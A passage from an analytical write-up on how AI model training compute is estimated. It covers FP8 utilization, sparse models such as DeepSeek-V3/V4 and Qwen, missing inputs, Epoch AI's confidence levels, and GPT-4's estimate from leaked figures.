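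The typical utilization range comes largely from runs in 16-bit formats. FP8 speeds up the multiplications, but chips also spend time moving data, and a sparse model adds to this because tokens must be sent to the chips that hold their experts. Suppose a BF16 run has a utilization of 40%, meaning that its multiplications would take 40% of the run's time at the chips' peak speed. Doing them all in FP8, which has twice the peak speed, cuts that to 20%. If everything else takes as long as before, the run finishes in 80% of the original time, but its utilization falls to 25% of the FP8 peak.

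The right peak speed for DeepSeek-V3 isn't obvious because the run mixed number formats. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the large multiplications by weights and kept more precise formats for sensitive parts, including the output layer, the routers and the comparisons in attention. If those three parts ran in BF16, they made up about 15% of the 250 billion operations per token, and a chip working at full speed on this mixture would average about 1,720 trillion FLOP/s. Counting attention, DeepSeek's chips averaged 386 trillion FLOP/s, or 22% of that peak. Even with this mixed peak, assuming the usual 30–50% utilization would therefore have overestimated the training compute.

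For a run like this one, combining the BF16 peak with the usual utilization range works better, giving estimates from 14% below to 44% above the 6ND figure. DeepSeek-V3 is only one run, though, and developers may learn to use FP8 more efficiently, in which case the BF16 peak would give estimates that are too low.

The choice of peak also affects estimates of chip time from compute, which the 2025 study of the environmental impacts of training made for models with no reported hours. At 40% of the FP8 peak, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.15 million H800-hours, less than half of what DeepSeek reported.

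Epoch AI counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one, so none of this changes the operation count. Counting them equally makes sense for comparing how much training models received, provided that FP8 training works about as well as BF16 training, which Zhao and colleagues say it does. It is less suitable for comparing costs, because two runs with the same recorded compute can need very different amounts of chip time.

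### Other sparse models

Qwen3-235B-A22B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has both parameter counts in its name: 235 billion total and 22 billion active. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, so 6ND with the active count gives 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba does not appear to have published GPU-hours for the pretraining run, so the estimate depends on Alibaba's two rounded figures and has no independent check like the one for DeepSeek-V3.

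The table adds three sparse models from 2026. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two of them, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, gives the figures for the third, Trinity Large.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | 6ND with active | 6ND with total |
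|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

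Estimating compute from total instead of active parameters would wrongly put all five models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for Epoch AI's list of the largest models, when none of them is above it. It would also make DeepSeek-V3 appear to have taken more compute than Qwen3-235B-A22B, when it actually took about 30% less.

A compiler who knows only a model's total parameter count can't use a standard ratio to estimate the active count. The active share is 9% for the Qwen model, 6% for DeepSeek-V3, and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Trinity Large. Guessing the share from another sparse model could make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of three, even if the token count were exact.

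Token counts can also be misread. The 20 trillion tokens in the title of DatologyAI's paper are the size of a dataset the company produced, part of which was used to train Trinity Large. The model's own training data came to 17 trillion tokens, so using the title's figure would make the estimate 18% too high. The summary at the start of *DeepSeek-V4* gives only a combined description of "more than 32 trillion tokens" for both models, while the body gives 32 trillion for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro.

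### DeepSeek-V4 and long contexts

DeepSeek designed V4 to handle contexts of a million tokens. It began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and extended them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. In a model with ordinary attention, 6ND would miss most of the work at the final length. V4 reduces that work with two kinds of attention, which mostly alternate from layer to layer:

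- **Compressed Sparse Attention** merges every four tokens into one entry. A smaller component, the indexer, scores all earlier entries, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores, up to 1,024 of them in Pro.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all earlier entries.

In both, a token also attends directly to the 128 most recent tokens. The report gives the dimensions in enough detail to estimate how many operations this takes for V4-Pro. The table compares this estimate with the result of the formula for ordinary attention. Both counts leave out the masked half of the context.

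| Sequence length | V4-Pro's attention as a share of 6N | Ordinary formula as a share of 6N |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6% | 4% |
| 65,536 | 16% | 58% |
| 1,048,576 | 110% | 936% |

These are upper estimates because they treat each sequence as a single document. DeepSeek packed several documents into a sequence and blocked attention between them.

Compression makes 6ND much more accurate at long context, but at a million tokens 6ND still misses about half of the compute. Most of the remaining attention compute comes from the indexer, which has to score every entry even though the model attends to a limited number of them, so its work grows with the context. The ordinary attention formula can't correct the estimate, because it overestimates attention more than eightfold at a million tokens and underestimates it at 4,096 tokens, since V4-Pro's heads are so wide.

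The effect on total compute depends on how many tokens DeepSeek used at each sequence length, which it doesn't give in its description of the training setup. Each 1% of tokens trained at the full million-token length would add about 1% to the total. If DeepSeek used long sequences only briefly, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, attention probably adds less than 10% to the total.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens of context, V4 processes one token with 27% of the compute used by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. This figure isn't suitable for a training compute database because it describes use of the finished model, not training. It is also given in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", a unit that evidently weights operations by their precision. The weighting matters for V4 because its indexer runs in FP4, a 4-bit format.

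V4's weight update also takes more compute, which 6ND leaves out. DeepSeek updated most of V4's weights with a method called Muon, which puts the matrix of proposed changes through ten rounds of matrix multiplication before each update. For the experts in V4-Pro, this takes roughly 150,000 operations per parameter, and it applies to all 1.6 trillion parameters, including those inactive for any given token, for a total of about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per update. Each update covers a batch of up to 94.4 million tokens. A batch of that size takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by 6ND, so Muon adds just under 1%. With batches a tenth as large, it would add almost 9%.

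DeepSeek's account of the pretraining setup doesn't give GPU-hours, so we can't use the hardware method to check the estimate for V4-Pro. The missing check matters because the estimate, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only 3% below 10²⁵. If the 49 billion active parameters include the input embedding, the estimate should be about 2% lower. But attention could add 6% even at the shortest sequence length, and V4-Pro has an extra prediction module like the one that added 4% to DeepSeek-V3. Post-training, which Epoch AI also counts, adds more compute. V4-Pro therefore probably belongs on a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, although 6ND alone puts it below that threshold.

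## ImageGPT, MedBERT and Qwen3.5: missing inputs and confidence levels

Many developers leave out at least one input that the compilers need for operation counting or the hardware method. The compilers then assume a value and give the record a confidence level based on how far off that value could be.

### Assumed number formats and utilization

Epoch AI's worked example of the hardware method is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that training the version called iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days", but did not give the number format. The V100 is the NVIDIA chip that preceded the A100. Epoch AI assumes a 16-bit format, FP16, because a major company did the training in 2020, and a utilization of 30%:

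2,500 V100-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization, the top of the typical range, the result would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format could change the estimate more. The peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s applies only to 16-bit arithmetic on the V100's tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices. For 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the peak is about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, which would lower the estimate to 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilization. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that developers typically used FP32 before 2019, which would place ImageGPT soon after the switch to 16-bit.

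MedBERT, a model of patients' medical records, has the same gap. Its developers trained it for one week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that these details could change the compute by a factor of four, and uses MedBERT as an example of a "Likely" estimate, meaning one within a factor of ten. A week on a V100 with tensor cores and 30% utilization comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a quarter of that is 5.7 × 10¹⁸. The tensor-core peak is eight times the FP32 peak, but a factor of four in actual compute is plausible because utilization is usually lower when the peak is higher, as it was with FP8 in DeepSeek-V3.

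The error also depends on which value the compiler enters. The higher figure could be four times too high, which is more than "Confident" allows. The geometric mean of the two figures, 1.1 × 10¹⁹, is within a factor of two of both. Epoch AI gives its ImageGPT example no confidence label, but by the same reasoning it would be "Likely" too, unless the compilers had good evidence that OpenAI used FP16.

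Some reports omit even the type of chip. For more speculative estimates, Epoch AI's guidance allows compilers to infer it from the institution and year, for example by assuming that Google used the current generation of TPUs, its own training chips.

### Assumed token counts

When an input for operation counting is missing, it is often the number of training tokens, as with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) plots models' scores on a mathematics competition against 6ND estimates of their training compute. For Qwen3.5, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the previous generation, Qwen3. Arrows on the chart mark larger budgets, which the paper infers from claims about the Qwen3.5 family as a whole and describes as unverified.

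Earlier generations suggest that 36 trillion tokens, the Qwen3 count, is too low for Qwen3.5. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 and 7 trillion for most Qwen2 models, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Carrying each generation's count over to the next would have produced counts too low by factors of 2.3, 2.6 and 2.0. It also hides any growth between generations, since a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters gets 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the same value that *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* gives for Qwen3-4B.

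The chart in *Limite 1B* also counts different training stages for different models:

| Model | Training counted | Known omission |
|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | Pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| VibeThinker 3B | The "Coder" stage | All other stages |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 1 trillion tokens of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training | Earlier pretraining |
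| Qwen3.5 | 36 trillion tokens, assumed from Qwen3 | Any tokens beyond 36 trillion |

Prignano and colleagues give 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP for Limite. Pretraining its 1.04 billion parameters on 237 billion tokens accounts for 1.48 × 10²¹, which leaves 13% for distillation and fine-tuning. They conclude that Limite needed one to three orders of magnitude less compute than the models that match its score. Counting the other models' missing stages would widen that gap, while counting Limite's reinforcement learning would narrow it. Before copying these values, a database compiler would have to work out which stages each one covers.

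DatologyAI's table in *Insights from Multilingual Curation* applies 6ND to 15 models and has smaller inconsistencies. It lists Tri-7B, from the Korean company Trillion Labs, with 7 billion parameters, but the compute value of 9.3 × 10²² FLOP matches the unrounded count of 7.76 billion. Using the rounded count would give a value 10% lower. For Sarvam-1, an Indian model, the table lists 4 trillion tokens, while another appendix describes a training corpus of 2 trillion. Two passes through the corpus would explain the difference. If training made only one pass, the compute value is twice what it should be.

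### Two older guesses

Researchers have also guessed token counts from the size of a text file. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on a 40-gigabyte collection of web pages called WebText. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, assumed that GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text contained 400 billion tokens and applied the same ratio to WebText. This gave 28 billion tokens for WebText and 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute for the largest GPT-2 model.

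OpenAI's own figures contradict that ratio. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes of WebText2, an extended version of WebText, which is 4.2 bytes per token. At 4.2 bytes per token, WebText has about 9.5 billion tokens, so the guess was three times too high. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar count of 9 billion. The 570 gigabytes may be a compressed size, since it implies only 1.4 bytes per token.

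The compute estimate may still be close, because developers can train on the same text several times. OpenAI did not report the number of training steps for GPT-2, but *Scaling Embedding Layers* describes its own runs of 80 billion tokens as roughly twice as long as GPT-2's. That implies GPT-2 trained on about 40 billion tokens, or more than four passes through WebText. If so, the largest GPT-2 took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the estimate in *Inverse Scaling* is only 30% too low, because overestimating the corpus largely offset leaving out the repeated passes.

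The guess for Qwen2.5 is harder to settle. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) assumed 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. This matches the proportions of Qwen2, where Alibaba used 12 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 7 trillion for the larger dense ones. Alibaba had relaxed its quality filter to reach 12 trillion and found little benefit, so it kept the smaller dataset for the larger models. That reason may not apply to Qwen2.5. The account of pretraining in Alibaba's report gives 18 trillion tokens for the series and no lower figure for the larger sizes. If the larger models also had 18 trillion, the guess underestimates their compute by 42%.

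*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses 18 trillion tokens for every Qwen2.5 size, but its compute values are 2.6 to 8.5 times what 6ND gives. For the model with 7 billion parameters, its table lists 3.62 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while 6ND gives 7.6 × 10²³. Attention appears to explain the difference. With the model's published dimensions, full attention at a context of 131,072 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, nearly four times as much as 6N. Adding this to 6N and multiplying by 18 trillion tokens gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation, with a context of either 131,072 or 32,768 tokens, reproduces the other five Qwen2.5 values to within 2%.

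These context lengths are much too long for most of the training. Alibaba began with sequences of 4,096 tokens and moved to 32,768 only in the final stage. At 4,096 tokens, attention adds 12% to the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, so the table's value is more than four times too high. The table also shows more compute for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the 3-billion-parameter one, even though both were trained on the same number of tokens. Comparing models of neighboring sizes is a quick way to check for such errors before copying a value from a paper.

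Published tables can also change. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) originally used 850 billion training tokens for Anthropic's models, and a later version corrected this to 400 billion. Compute values copied from the earlier version are about twice as high as the corrected ones.

### Models built from earlier models

Developers often start from a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch, and Epoch AI then counts the training of this base model too. For example, Alibaba made Qwen2-57B-A14B, a sparse model with 14 billion active parameters, by expanding the dense Qwen2-7B and training it on another 4.5 trillion tokens. Its compute has two parts:

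- **Training Qwen2-7B:** 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10¹² = 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- **Further training:** 6 × 14 × 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Leaving out the base model's compute would make the estimate 44% too low. Applying the 14 billion active parameters to all 11.5 trillion tokens would make it 44% too high, because the model was smaller for the first 7 trillion.

Including the base model's compute makes sense for comparing how much training went into each model, but it causes double counting when a user adds up records. The sum for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-57B-A14B includes the base model's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP twice. Ten fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B would add its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ten more times. It also affects counts of models above a threshold, since every fine-tuned version of Llama 2-70B exceeds 10²³ FLOP however little compute its developer used. A user can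 estimate the total compute that developers used by counting each base model once and adding only the later training of the models built on it. Epoch AI's 2024 guide had separate fields for the base model and the fine-tuning compute, which make this possible where contributors filled them in.

The same rule applies to pruning, in which a developer removes part of a trained model's weights. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B and then training the smaller model further. DatologyAI's table lists the smaller model at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on 9 trillion tokens. Including the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1-8B would make the total 14 times as high.

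In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Epoch AI's rule covers base models "used as components" and does not mention teachers. Read literally, the rule excludes the compute used to train and run a teacher, because the teacher is not part of the student. That compute can be large. Meta used outputs from Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B as training targets for Llama 3.2-1B. If the 70B model processed all 9 trillion training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, running it took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 23 times the student's own 5.4 × 10²². The distillation compute for Limite likewise includes training on the teachers' solutions but not generating them.

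### The three confidence levels

Epoch AI defines each confidence level as a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside the stated range for about one record in ten. The compilers choose a level based on how uncertain each input is.

| Level | 90% interval | Standard deviation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× | 0.29 OOM | The developer reports the value or all the inputs, or the only assumption has a narrow range, such as utilization |
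| Likely | Within 10× | 0.61 OOM | More of the inputs are ambiguous, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | Within about 31× | 0.91 OOM | The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for key inputs, as with GPT-4 |

The standard deviations are in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. They are calculated from Epoch AI's intervals, not reported by Epoch AI, and assume that the errors are log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the error has a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. For "Confident", the interval extends log₁₀ 3 = 0.477 OOM in each direction, so the standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29 OOM, or roughly a factor of two.

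Under the same assumption, the chance that a value is within a factor of two of the truth is 70% for "Confident", 38% for "Likely" and 26% for "Speculative". The log-normal form is convenient because the intervals are stated as factors, but it doesn't fit every case. MedBERT's developers either used the tensor cores or didn't, so the true value is probably near one of two figures rather than between them.

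Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the label "Speculative", which means a 90% interval from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷, a roughly thousandfold range. Epoch AI marks such models with a small question mark on its charts, but users who download the data have to check the confidence column.

One confidence label covers several fields, so a record may be labeled "Speculative" even though its compute value is accurate. This can happen when the developer reports the compute but the compilers have to guess the dataset size. Removing all "Speculative" records can therefore discard accurate compute values.

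### Combining errors from several inputs

The hardware method multiplies its inputs, so their errors add on a log scale. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be large in the same direction, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum.

Suppose that for ImageGPT the 90% intervals are a factor of 1.2 for the chip time, since OpenAI said "roughly", 1.67 for utilization and 4 for the number format. In logarithms these are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.60 OOM:

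√(0.08² + 0.22² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.65 OOM, or a factor of about 4.4

Multiplying the three factors directly would give 8. The number format contributes 87% of the combined variance. If OpenAI confirmed the format, the interval would shrink to a factor of 1.7, well within the "Confident" range. Learning the exact chip time instead would barely narrow the interval.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. If OpenAI used FP32, the chips had a lower peak speed but probably reached a higher share of it, so the errors in number format and utilization would partly cancel out. The true interval would then be narrower than the calculated one. Other errors reinforce each other. For example, a compiler who takes the parameter and token counts from the same unreliable leak could get both too high.

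### Are the levels accurate?

The confidence levels are the compilers' judgments, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published a test of whether 90% of the true values fall inside the intervals. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists auditing accuracy among the subjects of its documentation, which gives an error rate for the number-format field that staff fill in with the help of a language model. The rate was 4% in a check of 192 models, but that is little evidence of how accurate the compute values are. Epoch AI introduced the 90% intervals in an update before May 2025, so older records may have labels based on an earlier definition.

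The developers of the Llama and DeepSeek models published enough to estimate compute from both GPU-hours and 6ND, which allows a small test. A compiler who knew only the GPU-hours of the four Llama 2 models, the three Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-V3, and assumed 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak, would have come within a factor of three of the 6ND estimate for all eight, though only just for Llama 3.1-8B. The root-mean-square error is 0.18 orders of magnitude, smaller than the 0.29 that "Confident" implies.

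This is weak evidence that "Confident" is wide enough for estimates with an assumed utilization, because seven of the eight models come from one developer and all eight are unusually well documented. For dense models with reported parameters and tokens, the label is much too wide, since 6ND is usually within about 10% of the actual compute for large ones. Testing "Likely" and "Speculative" would require developers to disclose the compute of models they had kept secret, which they rarely do.

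## GPT-4: estimating a closed model from secondhand reports

Epoch AI uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. The database lists its training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware, so the inputs to the estimate come from press reports with anonymous sources.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. It does chart performance against training compute, to show that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the other runs as fractions of it. Readers could calculate GPT-4's compute from a FLOP figure for any one of the smaller runs, but OpenAI gave none.

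The date of GPT-4's training run helps identify the type of chip OpenAI used, but not the number of chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) dates the end of training to August 2022 and the release of the H100 to September 2022. OpenAI therefore most likely used A100s, the previous generation.

### The leaked figures

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, published detailed figures in July 2023. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that their information came "from many sources" but named none. The figures were in the section for paying subscribers, but soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) and KDnuggets (2023) reported the model's size and data. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, an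 anonymous copy of the leaked text, includes the hardware figures.

| Input | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; two per token |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion |
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s |
| Training time | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | About 32% to 36% |
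| Cost | About $63 million |

Epoch AI describes its source only as "secondhand reporting that lets us roughly estimate training duration and hardware". The source is very likely the SemiAnalysis article or the leak from it, because the leaked figures reproduce the database value. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch AI article that uses the database's training time for GPT-4, also gives the same 90 to 100 days as the leak.

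### Two calculations, one result

With the middle of each leaked range, the hardware method gives:

25,000 A100s × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ends of the ranges change this very little:

| Training time | 32% utilization | 36% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

For operation counting, the active parameters are the 55 billion that KDnuggets attributes to attention plus two experts of 111 billion. That makes 277 billion, which the leaked text rounds to 280 billion. With 13 trillion tokens, 6ND gives:

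6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Metaverse Imagen's copy of the leak has a total of its own, 2.15 × 10²⁵.

Some of the retellings could mislead a compiler. KDnuggets says generating one token takes 560 teraflops and calls this a rate, but it is a number of operations. The figure is also a thousand times too large, since 280 billion parameters at two operations each need 560 billion operations. The same article mentions two passes through some of the data. The 13 trillion tokens in the leaked text already include repeats, so multiplying by the number of passes would count the repeats twice.

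The database value may also leave out a later stage of training. The Decoder mentions fine-tuning on about 2 trillion more tokens to let the model process images. At 280 billion active parameters, that would add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 15%.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Both sets of inputs for GPT-4 come from the same unofficial article, whereas the developers of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 published both sets for their models. If Patel and Wong's sources were wrong or guessing, the two calculations for GPT-4 could agree and both be wrong.

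The hardware and 6ND estimates may not be independent. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. To match the 6ND result, they would need a utilization of 36.0% over 90 days or 32.4% over 100, the two ends of the leaked range. Someone probably calculated the utilization from the operation count, as with the Llama 2-70B record, in which case the hardware method would only return the 6ND figure.

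The $63 million cost also looks like it was calculated from other figures. Dividing it by 54 to 60 million A100-hours gives $1.05 to $1.17 an hour, so someone may have multiplied the chip time by a rental price of about a dollar an hour.

The leaked figures are consistent with one another, which is some evidence that they are genuine. The chip time and operation count together imply an ordinary utilization, close to the 34.5% for Llama 3.1-405B, whereas carelessly invented figures could easily have implied 5% or 150%. The leaked text also describes the model as divided into 15 stages for training, which splits the reported 120 layers evenly into groups of eight. But a well-informed guess would also produce consistent figures.

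An earlier rumor supports the total size but not the compute. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. That total is close to the later figure of 1.8 trillion, but the structure is different. Training on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each token used one of Hotz's experts, or 3.4 × 10²⁵ if each used two. It is also unclear whether his information was independent. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the software project PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same thing and that such information "is passed around".

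### How uncertain is the estimate?

The leaked ranges put GPT-4's compute within about 12% of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The "Speculative" label allows a factor of about 31 either way, or roughly 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The label's range is wider because it includes the possibility that the source is wrong. For example, if OpenAI had used 10,000 A100s instead of 25,000, the hardware estimate would fall to 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

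The width of the interval should depend mostly on how much the compiler trusts the source. Suppose a compiler thinks the leaked figures have an 80% chance of being right, and that if they are wrong, the error has the 0.91 OOM standard deviation of a "Speculative" record. A 90% interval then has to cover the 80% chance that the figures are right and half of the remaining 20%. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its center, so the interval extends 0.61 OOM, or a factor of about four, in each direction. If the chance is only 50%, the factor is about 15. A factor of 31 makes sense only if the compiler gives the leak almost no weight.

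Other evidence also makes the ends of that interval implausible. The low end is little more than twice the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for GPT-3, released in 2020. OpenAI would not have had enough chips to reach the high end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2023, more than a year after GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's entire computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s. Running all of it for 95 days at 40% utilization would produce 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half of the upper limit.

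"Likely", which means within a factor of ten, therefore seems a better fit. Epoch AI's publications don't treat the uncertainty consistently either. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" and keeps "Speculative" mainly for models with no figure. Cottier and colleagues assign an uncertainty of a factor of three to training chip-hours across the models in their cost study.

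### Later evidence

Epoch AI has hardly changed its estimate. An Epoch AI article with data up to May 2024 rounds it to 2 × 10²⁵, the mid-2025 list has 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Lee was still using the database's GPT-4 record in December 2025. This shows that the compilers found no reason to revise the figure, but it doesn't confirm that the figure is right.

The closest thing to outside support comes from another AI company, Inflection, which reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the newer model used at least as much. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and this lower bound is within 20% of the database value. However, Inflection could have taken its figure for GPT-4 from the same leak.

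Cost estimates can look like corroboration when they reuse the same inputs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They put the 2020 price of an A100 at $15,000, or about $31,000 per chip with servers and networking. At that price, 25,000 chips would cost about $770 million, so their estimate very likely depends on the leaked chip count.

The GPT-4 estimate also fits the growth trend. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 would bring the largest model to between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. Epoch AI presents this fit as support for the growth rate, so using the growth rate to support the GPT-4 estimate would be circular.

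### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 as its most capable model. Epoch AI lists it at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times the figure for GPT-4. Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives some information about almost every input to the compute calculation, but none of the values required to do it.

| Input | What Google disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | TPUv4s in pods of 4,096, across several data centers | Number of pods or chips |
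| Time | 97% of elapsed time went into useful new training steps | Duration of the run |
| Parameters | 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion for the two small Nano models | Ultra's parameters |
| Tokens | Method used to choose the number | The number itself |

A TPUv4 has a peak of about 275 trillion FLOP/s, so a full pod at 40% utilization performs 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Reaching 5.0 × 10²⁵ would take about 43 pod-months, for example 14 pods for three months or seven pods for six months. Google's description would fit a run half or twice that size equally well. The 97% figure is precise, but it only helps estimate utilization, which is already the best-known input.

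The information about tokens comes closer to revealing the compute. Google followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data is often summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter. If Ultra is a dense model and Google used that ratio, then D = 20N, and 6ND becomes 120N². A compute of 5.0 × 10²⁵ would imply about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Calculating the compute would still require one of those two numbers, because the ratio alone fits a model of any size. Since compute rises with the square of N, guessing the parameter count wrong by a factor of two would make the compute wrong by a factor of four.

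Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's training compute by combining an estimate from hardware details with one from benchmark scores. In 2023, SemiAnalysis had forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year. Five times the leaked GPT-4 figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's value for Ultra. The forecast is not a strong reason to raise the estimate, because it could have been wrong, or Google could have reached that level across several models.

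Epoch AI marks its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "Low-precision", but they are likely to be wrong in different ways. The GPT-4 estimate is probably close unless the leak was false, in which case it is probably far off. The official facts about Gemini Ultra allow a continuous range of values, and Epoch AI's figure is within that range.

### Closed models in 2026

Developers have since published even less. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, describes the documentation for the more recent ones, up to GPT-5.x, as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

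Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP describes the position in mid-2025 and includes no model from 2026. These are its entries for some of the most recent closed models:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and statements from xAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier and competing models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
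| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Comparison with an earlier Claude model |
| GPT-4.1, o1, o3 | None | Performance and OpenAI's resources suggest more than 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Performance and Google's resources suggest more than 10²⁵ |

A listed value can rest on very little evidence. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI starts from a guess at the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reasons that Opus 4, as a larger model, probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The listed value is 50% higher than the midpoint of that range on a log scale, 1.0 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI does not explain the difference on the list.

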